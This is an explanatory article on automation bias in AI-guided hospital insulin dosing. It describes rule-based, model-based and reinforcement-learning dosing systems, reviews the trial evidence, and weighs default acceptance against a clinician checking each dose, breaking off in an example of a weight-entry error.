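# Automation bias in AI-guided insulin dosing: when clinicians should follow the software and when they should override it

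## How insulin is dosed and what the software does

Insulin is the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's tissues. People with diabetes make too little of it or respond to it weakly, and severe illness can raise blood glucose even in people without diabetes. *Technology in the management of diabetes in hospitalised adults* (Thabit and Schofield, 2024) reports that 25–30% of hospitalized adults have diabetes. Insulin is the usual treatment in hospital, so nurses and doctors must decide many doses, often several a day for one patient. Some hospitals now use software to calculate them.

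Dosing software here means any program that calculates an insulin dose for a particular patient, whether from fixed rules, a model of the patient or machine learning. In an advisory, or open-loop, system, the dose takes effect only after a clinician confirms it. Automatic systems, mainly wearable insulin pumps, deliver insulin without a clinician confirming each dose. A clinician who has to confirm a dose can accept a bad one or reject a good one, and either mistake can hurt the patient.

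### Why insulin is hard to dose

Too much insulin causes harm within hours by lowering blood glucose too far. Clinicians call a level below about 70 mg/dL (milligrams per deciliter of blood) hypoglycemia. Below 54 mg/dL, the brain typically begins to run short of fuel, according to the American Diabetes Association's *Diabetes Care in the Hospital* (2024), and confusion, seizures and coma can follow. Too little insulin usually causes harm more slowly. *Improving the Clinical Interpretability of Inpatient Blood Glucose Monitoring* (2026) lists infection, delayed wound healing and longer hospital stays among the risks associated with high glucose. Harm can come faster in patients with type 1 diabetes, who make almost no insulin of their own. If a ward withholds their background dose, they can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within a day or so.

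Choosing a glucose target is therefore a trade-off, and the evidence on it has changed. In 2001 Van den Berghe and colleagues reported that a target of 80–110 mg/dL cut deaths by 40% in a surgical intensive care unit, compared with a target of 180–215. Later multicenter trials, including NICE-SUGAR in 2009, did not confirm this. Mortality was 27.5% with the tight target and 25% with a target of 140–180, and the tightly treated patients had 10 to 15 times as much hypoglycemia. It is less clear whether the hypoglycemia caused any deaths, since it is often a marker of the underlying disease. The American Diabetes Association now recommends 140–180 mg/dL for most patients in intensive care and 100–180 on ordinary wards, so a dose that would have seemed too low in 2001 may well be right today.

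The insulin dose needed to reach a fixed target keeps changing. *Coming of age*, a 2016 review of automated insulin delivery, reports that the insulin needs of a person with type 1 diabetes vary by about 30% overnight and 20% by day, with extremes from a third to three times the planned dose. The variation is larger from hour to hour. In *The high hourly overnight variability of insulin requirements* (2025), a study of 55 adults with type 1 diabetes, every participant's hourly overnight need had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) above 63%.

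*The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2024) reports that insulin needs vary most from day to day in adults with type 2 diabetes, but vary less in hospital than at home, perhaps because inpatients move little and eat less. By contrast, *From Device Data to Trusted Decision Support* (2026), a commentary, describes insulin needs in hospital as difficult to predict. Both are probably right, because insulin needs are fairly steady on an uneventful day in hospital but change suddenly with an operation, a cancelled meal or a new drug. High doses of steroids, for example, can call for 40–60% more mealtime and correction insulin, and the increased dose becomes an overdose when the steroid stops.

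Critically ill patients' response to insulin is least stable on the first day, when clinicians and software have the fewest readings to guide dosing. *Variability of insulin sensitivity during the first 4 days of critical illness* (2012) measured how much that response changed from hour to hour. The spread of those changes shrank by 32% between the first day and the second, then by 20% and 14% over the next two days.

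### Infusions in intensive care, injections on the ward

Critically ill patients generally receive insulin as a continuous infusion into a vein. The effect fades soon after the pump slows, so a nurse can correct a rate that is too high if someone checks the glucose. The American Diabetes Association requires a check every 30 minutes to two hours, but checks are often less frequent in practice. Pujia, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units*, surveyed 128 nurses and nurse coordinators in late 2025. About 93% reported a standard protocol, but only about a third reported hourly checks before glucose had stabilized, and another third reported checks every four hours.

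Those are self-reports from volunteers, but measured intervals look no better. In one American unit that Pujia and colleagues cite, 36.1% of readings were more than ten minutes late, and 17.8% of the late readings were below 80 mg/dL, compared with 11.6% of the on-time ones. Software alone does not fix this, because a rate calculated from a two-hour-old reading may no longer suit the patient.

On ordinary wards, nurses inject insulin under the skin. Basal insulin, given once or a few times a day, covers the body's needs between meals and overnight. Mealtime insulin limits the rise in blood glucose from food. A correction dose lowers blood glucose that is already high, and the nurse usually adds it to the mealtime injection. Nurses check blood glucose before meals, or every four to six hours in patients who are not eating. Insulin cannot be removed once injected, so if a patient vomits lunch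 after a mealtime dose, the remedy is to give sugar to keep blood glucose from falling too low.

Much of this work falls to staff who do not specialize in diabetes. Thabit and Schofield describe complicated protocols, thin staffing and a fear of hypoglycemia. Many wards rely on correction doses alone, known as the sliding scale, which treat high readings only after they occur. The American Diabetes Association discourages this approach for most patients. Staff also leave doses unchanged when they aren't working. In one study of inpatient hypoglycemia that the Association cites, 75% of patients had no change to their basal insulin before the next injection.

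### One dose, worked by hand

The arithmetic is simple. The example below follows the rules of a calculator described by Toyoshima, de Souza and colleagues (2015) in *New digital tool to facilitate subcutaneous insulin therapy orders*. They built it at a São Paulo hospital where only 1% of inpatients with known diabetes had been receiving the full combination of basal and mealtime insulin. The example is an illustration, not clinical guidance.

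Take a patient who weighs 80 kg and eats three meals a day. The rules start from 0.4 units of insulin per kilogram per day:

80 × 0.4 = 32 units a day

Half of that, 16 units, is basal. The other 16 units, spread over three meals, come to about 5 units per meal.

For the correction, the clinician needs to know how far one unit lowers this patient's glucose. A rule of thumb for rapid-acting insulin, the 1800 rule, divides 1,800 by the daily dose:

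1,800 ÷ 32 ≈ 56 mg/dL per unit

Suppose the reading before lunch is 250 mg/dL and the target is 140:

(250 − 140) ÷ 56 ≈ 2 units

The lunchtime injection is then 5 + 2 = 7 units.

The starting figure of 0.4 is a guess about how much insulin the patient needs. The São Paulo calculator lowers it in steps of 0.05 for risk factors such as old age or poor kidney function. Two steps lower it to 0.3, for a daily total of 24 units, including 4 at each meal. Each unit is then expected to lower glucose by 75 mg/dL, so the correction falls to about 1.5 units and the total dose for the same reading of 250 falls from 7 units to 5.5.

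Whether the patient eats lunch matters more. If the patient does not eat, 2 units are enough to bring glucose down to 140 mg/dL. By the same rule, the 5 mealtime units would lower it by another 280 mg/dL, twice the amount left. In practice glucose would not fall that far, because the body releases stored glucose and staff give sugar. Still, an uneaten lunch makes a sensible 7-unit dose dangerous, and the dose alone does not indicate whether the patient ate.

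### Three kinds of dosing software

Software with fixed rules automates this kind of arithmetic. *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart* (Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that used one such program, GlucoTab from Graz, Austria, with 30 hospital patients. The program uses age, weight and kidney function to calculate a starting daily dose, half basal and half mealtime insulin. It then recalculates the daily dose from the last 24 hours of glucose readings, and a doctor confirms the total once a day. After each reading (morning, noon, evening and bedtime), the nurse sees a suggested injection, which depends on whether a meal is scheduled, not on whether the patient eats it.

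Doctors and nurses may override GlucoTab at any time, which means giving a dose other than the one the software advised. The pilot excluded people with type 1 diabetes, pregnant women and patients on intravenous feeding. Such limits define a program's scope, which is the patients and circumstances for which its makers built and tested it.

Software with a patient model replaces the rule of thumb with an estimate of insulin sensitivity that it updates as readings come in. *Pilot proof of concept clinical trials of Stochastic Targeted (STAR) glycemic control* (2011) describes STAR, an intensive-care system that researchers tried on seven patients in Christchurch, New Zealand. Every hour, the program fits a mathematical model of metabolism to the patient's recent readings to estimate current insulin sensitivity, roughly the quantity that the 1800 rule is used to estimate from the daily dose.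 It uses this value to predict how glucose would respond to a given amount of insulin and nutrition. Because sensitivity may change before the next reading, a statistical model estimates how much it could change in the next one to three hours, which gives a range of glucose outcomes for each option. The output is advice on both insulin and feeding.

EndoTool, an American product for intravenous insulin, also keeps a running model of each patient. Pennic (2026), in *Glooko Launches EndoTool IV Cloud*, relays the company's description that the software uses glucose response, kidney function and insulin sensitivity to calculate the next adjustment to the infusion. The company also advertises a severe-hypoglycemia rate of 0.0013% among patients with badly impaired kidneys. As a share of patients, that would be about one case in 77,000, which seems implausibly low. The figure is presumably a share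 of glucose readings, which is a much weaker claim.

Machine learning fits a program to past patients' records instead of using dosing rules written by experts. GLUCOSE, a system for the first day after heart surgery, uses the patient's current state to calculate an insulin dose for the hour. Like RL-DITR, a system for type 2 diabetes, it uses reinforcement learning, a method that scores choices by their results and adjusts the program to favor those that score well.

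*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) compares doses from its model, GLUCOSE, with those given by the treating clinicians. Two senior endocrinologists, who could see how each case had turned out, wrote reference doses for ten patients in each of two datasets. In the first dataset, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the reference doses by an average of 0.9 units, and the clinicians' by 1.97. In the second, which came from outside the development data, the average differences were 1.90 and 2.24 units. The comparison used stored records, so it measured agreement with experts and did not directly test how the doses would have affected patients.

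Few learned systems have gone further than that. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Insulin Recommendations and Therapy Outcomes* (Panagiotou, Strømmen and colleagues, 2025) tabulates 21 studies, nearly all of reinforcement learning, and only two of them include any clinical comparison. One system, iNCDSS, has reached hospital patients. It adjusts insulin in type 2 diabetes, and *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) reports a randomized trial of it.

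Routine use of dosing software varies among hospitals in 2026. *From Device Data to Trusted Decision Support* reports that some hospitals still work mainly from paper protocols, while others use calculators inside the electronic record or a dedicated platform, and that machine learning is still rarely used. The Austrian guideline *Hospital diabetes management (Update 2026)* (2026) names only one certified hospital system in Europe, GlucoTab. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared an updated version of Glytec's competing system, Glucommander, on May 27, 2026. Glytec says that more than 400 hospitals use its platform and calls the technology AI-driven, but a nurse can learn little from that label about how a dose was calculated. ConsultantLive's *FDA Clears EndoTool IV Cloud for Inpatient IV Insulin Dosing Support* (2026) reported that EndoTool's cloud version,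 which uses the same dosing algorithm as its predecessor, was cleared on May 14. It went on sale in November. The São Paulo calculator is still in use as InsulinAPP, which *A decade of InsulinAPP* (2025) says has grown into a full glucose-management system for doctors who are not diabetes specialists.

### Automation bias and the errors around it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to a commission error, where the clinician follows wrong advice, or an omission error, where the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Under-reliance is the opposite problem, where the clinician rejects advice that was better than what they did instead.

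The table returns to the 80 kg patient with a reading of 250 before lunch. The software advises 7 units in every cell.

| | Nurse follows the advice | Nurse overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right:** the patient eats lunch | Correct acceptance. The 7 units cover the meal and bring glucose back toward 140 mg/dL. | Under-reliance. Afraid of hypoglycemia, the nurse gives 3 units. They do not even cover the meal, and glucose climbs well above 250. |
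| **Advice wrong:** the patient is too nauseated to eat, but the schedule still shows lunch | Commission error. Five of the 7 units have no food to work on, and hypoglycemia follows within hours. | Justified override. The nurse sees the untouched tray, gives the 2-unit correction and checks again. |

An omission error doesn't fit in any cell of the table, because there is no advice to follow or override. If a patient's tube feeding stops at 2 a.m. while insulin is still acting, the American Diabetes Association calls for an immediate dextrose (sugar) infusion. But if the next glucose reading isn't due until 6 a.m. and no alert appears, a nurse used to waiting for prompts may do nothing.

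The table also doesn't show whether the nurse checked the advice. A nurse who looked at the tray before giving 7 units and one who simply pressed "confirm" are counted in the same cell if the patient eats. Their results differ only when the advice is wrong, so a count of accepted doses cannot measure automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes the careful habit as calibrated reliance, in which the clinician thinks the case through before looking at the program's answer, weighs that answer alongside the other evidence, and investigates any conflict between them. A clinician with uncalibrated reliance starts from the program's answer and defers to it in a conflict. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a scale, not as measured groups of clinicians.

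Dosing software can prevent some errors more easily than others. *Hospital Diabetes Meeting 2020* (Umpierrez, Rushakoff and colleagues, 2020) summarizes a talk about preventable hypoglycemia at one Florida hospital, given in a session that Glytec sponsored. The hospital traced the hypoglycemia to four causes: doses given while earlier insulin was still acting, failure to follow policy, a wrong starting dose, and failure to adjust when the patient's needs changed. A program that records every injection can guard against overlapping doses, and it can calculate a starting dose more consistently than a tired junior doctor. Adjusting to a change in the patient's needs is harder, because somebody has to notice the change and enter it.

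People who weigh these errors differently favor different rules for who makes the final dosing decision. Some think clinicians should follow the software by default and override it only for a specific reason. Others think a clinician should independently check every dose before the patient receives it. Still others would let the software dose without a clinician confirming each dose, within limits that clinicians have set beforehand.

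## The case for following the software by default

A clinician who works out every dose personally will sometimes forget a step, misread a trend or fall back on habit. *Automation of Evidence-Based Care Creates a Learning Healthcare System*, a 2023 conference abstract by the University of Utah physician Alan Morris, makes a general case for detailed decision software based on this weakness. Morris objects to what he calls the Hippocratic model of decision-making, in which clinicians approve almost every intervention based on their own training and experience. He thinks people working this way cannot reliably give patients all the care they need and nothing more, because human judgment has limits and biases that expertise alone does not remove.

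Morris has little faith in most existing decision aids either. An instruction such as "adjust the infusion to keep glucose in range" leaves the hard part, deciding how to adjust it, to each nurse, and nurses decide differently. He proposes a protocol so detailed that different clinicians with the same information about a patient reach the same decision, a property he calls replicability.

Replicability also matters for research. Clemmer, Weaver and colleagues (2012), a group that includes Morris, argue that unnecessary variation in care makes it harder to find out which treatments work. If one nurse raises an infusion by one unit an hour and another raises it by three for the same reading, a trial of two glucose targets becomes partly a comparison of nurses. On this view, an override can make research harder even when it doesn't harm the patient.

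One of the group's eProtocol programs, eProtocol-insulin, gives bedside staff explicit instructions for intravenous insulin, which they can accept or decline. Morris, Orme and Truwit (2008), in *A replicable method for blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, studied its use in four intensive care units. Clinicians followed 91–98% of its recommendations, and the spread of glucose readings was similar in all four hospitals. At one hospital, 39% of readings fell within the target range with the software, compared with 21% with a simple guideline. At another, 42% did with the software, compared with 28% with a paper protocol.

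A second 2008 study, *Multicenter validation of a computer-based clinical decision support tool for glucose control*, tested the program in eleven more units, five of them for children. Clinicians accepted 11,773 of 12,645 instructions, or 93%. Only 0.18% of readings were at or below 40 mg/dL, a lower rate than in earlier trials of intensive insulin treatment. But nurses reported that using the program was as much work as managing a mechanical ventilator, although most felt it had little effect on their other duties.

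Conditions were favorable for those acceptance rates, since the study enrolled only patients whose doctors already intended to bring glucose down to normal. Morris's four units used a target of 80–110 mg/dL, the same tight range that the NICE-SUGAR trial linked to higher mortality a year later. A replicable protocol applies a mistaken target as consistently as a sound one. Someone who shares Morris's view could answer that a hospital can correct one written target in an afternoon but may need years to change the habits of a hundred nurses. That seems right, as long as someone is checking whether the target is sound.

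### Dosing errors on paper

The most direct evidence for following the software by default comes from a simulation with 51 intensive-care nurses at the University of Maryland Medical Center. MDedge's *Automated Insulin Protocol Reduces Errors, Saves Time* describes the study, which Anthony Lee and colleagues ran when tight glucose control was still a common aim. Each nurse worked through seven written cases using both a paper insulin protocol and a computer version. Each case gave the patient's current insulin dose and the latest and previous glucose readings, and the nurse chose a new dose and a time for the next check.

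The nurses made 82 dosing errors in 357 answers on paper, a rate of 23%, and 4 in 357 answers with the computer. One nurse seems to have made all 4. With the computer, errors in timing the next glucose check also fell from 47 to 8, and the task took six minutes instead of nine.

A newer simulation shows where errors with paper protocols come from. *Smart agent system for insulin infusion protocol management* (Rosen, Romig and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 critical care nurses at Johns Hopkins. Under the hospital's paper protocol, a nurse looks up the current and previous glucose readings, calculates the hourly change, and finds an instruction in one table. If the instruction is to change the rate, the nurse uses a multiplier to look up the size of the change in a second table, then adds it to or subtracts it from the current rate. The software did all of this and sent the result to the infusion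 pump, where the nurse confirmed it.

The nurses made 20 errors in 120 cases by hand and none with the software. Six of the errors moved the rate in the wrong direction. One nurse set the pump to 2 units an hour when the protocol called for 6. Twelve of the wrong rates were too low and eight were too high. Practice did not obviously help. Nurses who used the protocol more than once a week erred in 22% of their cases, compared with 15% for those who used it monthly, but the frequent group had only three nurses, so the difference could easily be chance.

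Both simulations support a narrower claim than Morris's. Rosen and colleagues defined an error as any departure from the rate in the protocol, so software that runs the protocol correctly will have an error rate close to zero even if the protocol doesn't suit the patient. They also left out cases that called for stopping the infusion or leaving the protocol, as well as the second nurse who normally checks the arithmetic. The results do show that people are bad at this arithmetic, and that a nurse who overrides the software because of a hand calculation is probably making a mistake.

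Hospitals report similar gains in everyday use. In a 2020 talk, *Computer-Guided Insulin Dosing*, Kulasa concluded that computer-guided infusions bring better compliance, more time in range and less variability than typical paper protocols. Kulasa was not a neutral party, because Kulasa's hospital, UC San Diego, has run its own program since 2004, but such long use also suggests that the program works.

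### How RL-DITR learns a dose

Clinicians who follow fixed-rule software by default are trusting a protocol that experts wrote and can read, but with a learned system they have to trust doses that no expert wrote a rule for. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) give an unusually full account of how one such system, RL-DITR, arrives at its doses in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. They trained it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai, covering almost 120,000 days of treatment.

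The program divides each day into seven periods, from before breakfast to bedtime. It compresses everything recorded about the patient so far (glucose readings, laboratory tests, diagnoses, drugs, insulin doses) into a list of numbers called the state. The program's patient model uses the state and a possible insulin dose to predict the next state, including the next glucose reading. It can simulate a whole day by feeding each predicted state back into the model.

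These simulations are rough. The predicted glucose differed from the actual reading by an average of 38 mg/dL in one test set and 41 mg/dL in another. For the 80 kg patient in the earlier example, whose glucose falls by about 56 mg/dL per unit, that error equals the effect of roughly two-thirds of a unit of insulin.

Wang and colleagues then give each glucose value a score, or reward, using a standard formula for glucose risk rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Their printed formula seems to have a misplaced bracket, so the values here come from the usual form. The reward peaks at 1 when glucose is about 112 mg/dL and falls to 0 at 180. It reaches its minimum of −1 at about 220, and any value below 70 also scores −1.

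Suppose the patient model predicts a glucose of 160 mg/dL after a 7-unit dose and 65 after a 10-unit dose. The formula scores 160 at about 0.4 and 65 at −1, so the program favors 7 units. But the formula gives the same −1 to a glucose of 69 as to 40, even though a patient at 40 may be unconscious. On the high side, 220 scores no better than 400. The developers made these judgments before the program was used on any patient, and a doctor who reads only the recommended dose cannot see them.

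The part of the program that chooses doses, the policy model, looks further ahead than the next reading. It adds up the rewards over the coming periods and counts each one 10% less than the one before:

R = r₁ + 0.9r₂ + 0.81r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next period, r₂ for the one after, and so on. By the seventh period a reward counts for about half as much as the first. A dose that corrects lunch but causes hypoglycemia at bedtime can therefore lose to a smaller dose.

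Training adjusts the policy model to make a total penalty as small as possible:

L = L(recorded) + L(simulated) + L(clinician)

The first term falls when the policy gives a higher probability to doses that were followed by high rewards in the hospital records. The second does the same for doses the policy tries on the patient model, so the policy can explore choices that no doctor made. The third grows as the policy's dose moves away from the one the clinician gave. This last term is ordinary supervised learning, which trains a program to copy examples, and Wang and colleagues include it to keep doses within a range that clinicians would consider safe. All three terms have equal weight.

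To produce a day's doses, the program builds candidate plans one period at a time, keeps the ten with the highest predicted value at each step, and recommends the highest-ranked plan. Its recommendations are a compromise between what doctors in Shanghai usually did and what the simulation predicts would have worked better.

### Agreement with experts

Wang and colleagues first compared RL-DITR with 15 physicians on the records of 40 patients. A panel of three endocrinologists, each with at least 15 years' experience, wrote a reference dose for each of 226 injections without knowing who had proposed which dose. The software's average error against the panel was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, who had one to three years' experience, and 1.27 for intermediate physicians. Senior physicians had a smaller average error than the software, at 0.95 units.

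The ranking is much the same for GLUCOSE, a system for heart-surgery patients. Its developers trained it on hospital records from 5,228 patients, with over 70 measurements for each hour. It differs from RL-DITR in two ways that matter for safety. GLUCOSE estimates the whole range of outcomes that might follow a dose, so averaging doesn't hide a small chance of severe hypoglycemia. It also penalizes doses that are rare in the records, because there is little evidence about their effects.

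*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* also reports how closely six clinicians other than the treating clinicians matched the endocrinologists' reference doses for the same 20 patients. The table gives each group's average error in units of insulin, per injection for RL-DITR and per hour for GLUCOSE.

| Comparison | Software | Senior doctors | Intermediate doctors | Junior doctors | Nurse practitioners |
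|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR, 40 patients | 1.18 | 0.95 | 1.27 | 1.46 | – |
| GLUCOSE, 10 patients from the development hospital | 0.90 | 0.82 | – | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| GLUCOSE, 10 patients from other hospitals | 1.90 | 1.58 | – | 2.15 | 2.28 |

None of the GLUCOSE differences in the table is statistically significant, as expected with two clinicians in each group. The conditions favored the clinicians, though, because they, like the endocrinologists, could see what had happened after each dose, while GLUCOSE had only the information available at that hour. Two other senior intensivists then rated all the dosing plans without knowing their origin, and found GLUCOSE's at least comparable to the clinicians' for safety, effectiveness and acceptability.

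The ranking is important to the case for following the software by default because people who are not diabetes specialists set many hospital doses. In all three comparisons, the software was closer to the specialists than the less experienced clinicians were.

Agreement with experts doesn't prove that a dose is right, and RL-DITR's agreement with the panel may partly reflect local custom. The panel came from Zhongshan Hospital, which also supplied training records, and the program's third penalty term trains it to imitate the doctors in those records. A blinded review of cases from another hospital partly addresses this concern. Experts preferred the software's plan to the treating doctor's in 64.2% of comparisons, and in 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. But the review still measured only experts' opinions of doses on paper.

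Both teams also found that real patients' glucose control was best when the dose a clinician had given was close to the one the software would have advised, and worse as the two diverged. This pattern could appear even if the software's advice were no better than the clinician's, because a patient whose glucose swings unpredictably is likely to have both poor control and a clinician who departs from the usual dose.

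GLUCOSE's developers tried to address this by statistically estimating what would have happened under its doses. Its estimated score was 0.0 on the internal test set, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians (higher is better). On patients from other hospitals the gap was much smaller, −0.63 against −1.02. The developers had trained 200 versions and picked the one that did best on the internal test set, which probably inflated the first result, so the second is more reliable.

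GLUCOSE's doses differed most from the clinicians' when glucose was around 140 mg/dL. In those cases, clinicians in the internal test set gave an average of 5.9 units, whereas GLUCOSE would have given 1.8. The lower dose seems better by current standards, since 140 is already at the bottom of the range now recommended in intensive care. But the records go back to 2008, before NICE-SUGAR, and some of those clinicians may have been aiming lower on purpose. If so, the doses differed because the glucose targets did, and a better calculation would not settle which target was right.

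GLUCOSE's developers propose to run it silently alongside normal care and then test it in a clinical trial before it guides any treatment. GLUCOSE has no direct information on food, but this matters less on the first day after surgery, when most patients eat little or nothing.

### From the bedside to a randomized trial

In May 2022, three endocrinologists at Zhongshan Hospital reviewed 40 of RL-DITR's dosing plans at the bedside and found about 70% acceptable. After working with the system for at least two weeks, they repeated the review and adopted 77.5%. Wang and colleagues report that adoption rose by 31.25% between the two reviews. If they mean a relative increase, the first adoption rate would be about 59%.

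They interpret the rise as growing trust, and that trust may well have been deserved. A doctor who has watched a program give sensible doses for two weeks has some evidence that it is reliable. But the rise would also appear if doctors were just getting used to accepting the program's recommendations. Rosen's nurses also trusted their software more the second time they used it, and it had never given them a wrong dose to catch.

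Wang and colleagues then treated 16 patients for up to five days each. Physicians could reject any of the software's recommendations but accepted 90.2% of them. Average glucose fell from 200 mg/dL in the first 24 hours to 155 in the last, and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 70 mg/dL barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%, and nobody had severe hypoglycemia. The study had no comparison group, and most of these patients, who were eating standard meals in a specialist ward, would probably have improved under any competent doctor.

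The iNCDSS trial supplies the missing comparison. An overlapping team from Zhongshan Hospital ran it on endocrinology wards at three Chinese hospitals, in patients admitted for poorly controlled type 2 diabetes. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports that the researchers screened 305 people and randomized 149. For 75 patients, iNCDSS recommended the next 24 hours' insulin and a physician reviewed the doses on the morning round. For the other 74, senior endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience set the doses. Treatment lasted five days. Patients wore glucose sensors, but physicians in both groups dosed only from finger-prick readings.

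Patients in the software group spent 76.4% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, compared with 73.6% under the senior endocrinologists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 2.7 percentage points runs from −2.7 to 8.0, so the trial does not show that the software was better. The researchers aimed only to show that it was not much worse, and had decided in advance to tolerate a loss of up to 6 points, or about 86 minutes a day. The lower end of the interval is a loss of about 39 minutes a day, which is within that limit.

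Safety was similar too. Neither group had any severe hypoglycemia, and patients spent 3.3% of the time between 54 and 70 mg/dL with the software and 3.1% without it. Glucose before breakfast was lower in the software group (131 mg/dL against 142), but this was one of many secondary comparisons, which the researchers treated as exploratory. Patients in the software group also received less insulin, but this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for starting doses.

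Physicians accepted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations (98.9%), so the trial in effect tested following the software by default. It is the best evidence that this policy can work. The ten physicians who completed a questionnaire rated the system 4.2 out of 5 for saving time and 4.4 for safety. Because physicians rejected only eight recommendations, the trial can't show whether their review prevented a serious error or two or made no difference.

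The trial compared the software with senior endocrinologists, which is a demanding standard. Defenders of the default can fairly say that most hospital patients never see such a specialist, and that software that does as well as one with ten years' experience ought to do better than a tired junior doctor on a surgical ward. But the trial didn't include surgical wards, and it excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections, acute complications of diabetes, or an operation during their stay. The researchers acknowledge that the results do not cover patients on steroids or nutritional support, or those whose glucose was high because of acute illness. Insulin needs change fastest in these excluded groups, and non-specialists look after many of these patients. The endocrinologists had also chosen each patient's type of insulin regimen before the software began adjusting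 doses, so specialists had already made some of the treatment decisions.

There is little other randomized evidence. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched the literature up to July 2026 and found seven randomized trials of insulin systems that use machine learning or other adaptive methods. Five involved people with type 1 diabetes, and one of those had only six participants. None of the seven found an increase in severe hypoglycemia, but trials this small and short would probably miss a modest increase in a rare event. Rodrigues and colleagues consider the iNCDSS trial robust but note that its follow-up was short and that it took place on specialized wards.

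### Glucose control and survival

Most of this evidence measures glucose, on the assumption that patients benefit when more of their readings fall within range. The 2023 TGC-Fast trial tested a version of that assumption in intensive care. An earlier trial had found that tight control increased mortality. *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, the published TGC-Fast protocol, explains that the question remained open because critics thought the earlier trial's method of controlling glucose might have been unreliable. The TGC-Fast researchers therefore used LOGIC-Insulin, validated software that the LOGIC-2 trial had compared with dosing by nurses, to keep one group at 80–110 mg/dL. In the other group, clinicians started insulin only when glucose rose above 215, and then aimed for 180–215. No patients received early intravenous feeding.

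In a trial that randomized 9,230 patients, Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues found that tight glucose control changed neither how long patients needed intensive care nor how many died (*Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*). There were some smaller benefits, with severe kidney injury and one kind of liver dysfunction appearing less common in the tightly controlled group, according to the news summary *Tight Blood-Glucose Control Without Early Parenteral Nutrition* (2023).

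TGC-Fast compared two glucose targets, not software with clinicians, so it does not count against LOGIC-Insulin. It supports Morris and his colleagues in one respect: they wanted replicable dosing so that trials could give clear answers, and a validated program helped to test a question that an earlier trial had left in dispute. But moving thousands of patients from a loose target to a tight one did not save lives, so an extra 2.7 points of time in range on an endocrinology ward is not evidence that patients will live longer.

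The explanation may be how hospitals now feed critically ill patients. *Protective nutrition strategy in the acute phase of critical illness*, a 2025 review, notes that the first trials of tight control, which did find fewer deaths, gave patients intravenous nutrition early. This drove glucose very high in the comparison groups. In TGC-Fast, patients under the loose target received less energy at first and had much milder hyperglycemia, so insulin had less harm to prevent. Dosing software is likely to save more lives where glucose control is still poor than in a unit that already avoids extreme glucose levels.

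## The case for a clinician's check on every dose

People who want a clinician to check every dose can accept most of the evidence for following the software, including evidence that nurses make mistakes when calculating insulin doses. They argue that the software relies on what staff have entered, so its dose can be wrong for reasons that someone at the bedside could notice. They also argue that a person has to be accountable for the dose.

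The first claim comes mainly from human-factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together. They treat the glucose meter, the nurse, the program and the pump as one system, and expect errors where information passes from one to the next.

The second claim comes mainly from ethicists. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes the World Health Organization's principle of human autonomy, under which medical AI must leave clinicians able to judge independently and "the final decision should remain with humans". Gitau writes about software that classifies bone-marrow cells to diagnose a blood cancer, but the argument also applies to insulin. A patient harmed by a dose can ask the nurse who gave it for a reason, and the nurse ought to have a better one than that the software recommended it.

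Professional bodies take a similar view. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy of the US Federation of State Medical Boards that holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Legal liability is a separate question, but clinicians who will be blamed for a dose can reasonably ask for the chance to refuse it. Doctors' organizations also have their own standing to protect. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected in 2026 to claims that AI is better informed than doctors, saying these claims diminish physicians' expertise.

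A doctor who signs for a dose without looking at it takes responsibility for it but does not make the patient safer. The safety case for a check therefore depends on how otherwise reliable software produces a bad dose, and on whether a clinician could tell that the dose was wrong.

### Wrong inputs

A 2010 study from Vanderbilt University covered 38 months of computerized insulin infusions in two intensive care units, where nurses read the glucose meter and typed the value into the program. In 5.3% of 189,499 dosing instances, the typed value did not match the meter. The mismatches triggered 93 false alerts and suppressed 170 alerts, about one a week, that should have prompted a nurse to call a physician.

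The researchers then recalculated the doses from the meter's values. Across all the mismatches, the recalculated doses were similar to the ones patients had received, so most typing errors had little effect. The doses differed more when a mismatch preceded low or high glucose. Before hypoglycemia (here below 60 mg/dL), the median dose given was 3.5 units, while the correct reading would have produced 2.7. Before high glucose, patients received 3.3 units instead of 4.7. The study looked back at records, so it can't prove that the right doses would have prevented those episodes, though the researchers think they might have.

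Copying errors continued after that study. Sowan, Vera and colleagues (2019), in *Transcription Errors of Blood Glucose Values and Insulin Errors*, audited 5,049 glucose tests from 234 patients in a trauma unit where nurses followed an insulin protocol. Of the readings nurses copied into the electronic record, 8% were wrong, usually by only a few mg/dL. Copying errors in the paper log and the electronic record together led to 30 wrong insulin doses in 25 patients, ranging from 10 units too little to 3 units too much. Sowan and colleagues want hospitals to connect the meters to the record, which would remove these errors without requiring anyone to check for them.

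A wrong weight can do more damage than a wrong reading, because it affects every dose calculated from it. Take the 80 kg patient from the earlier example, who weighs 176 pounds, and suppose that someone enters 176 as kilograms. The same rules now give:

176 × 0.4 ≈ 70 units a day, of which 35 are for meals

35 ÷ 3 ≈ 11.7 units for lunch

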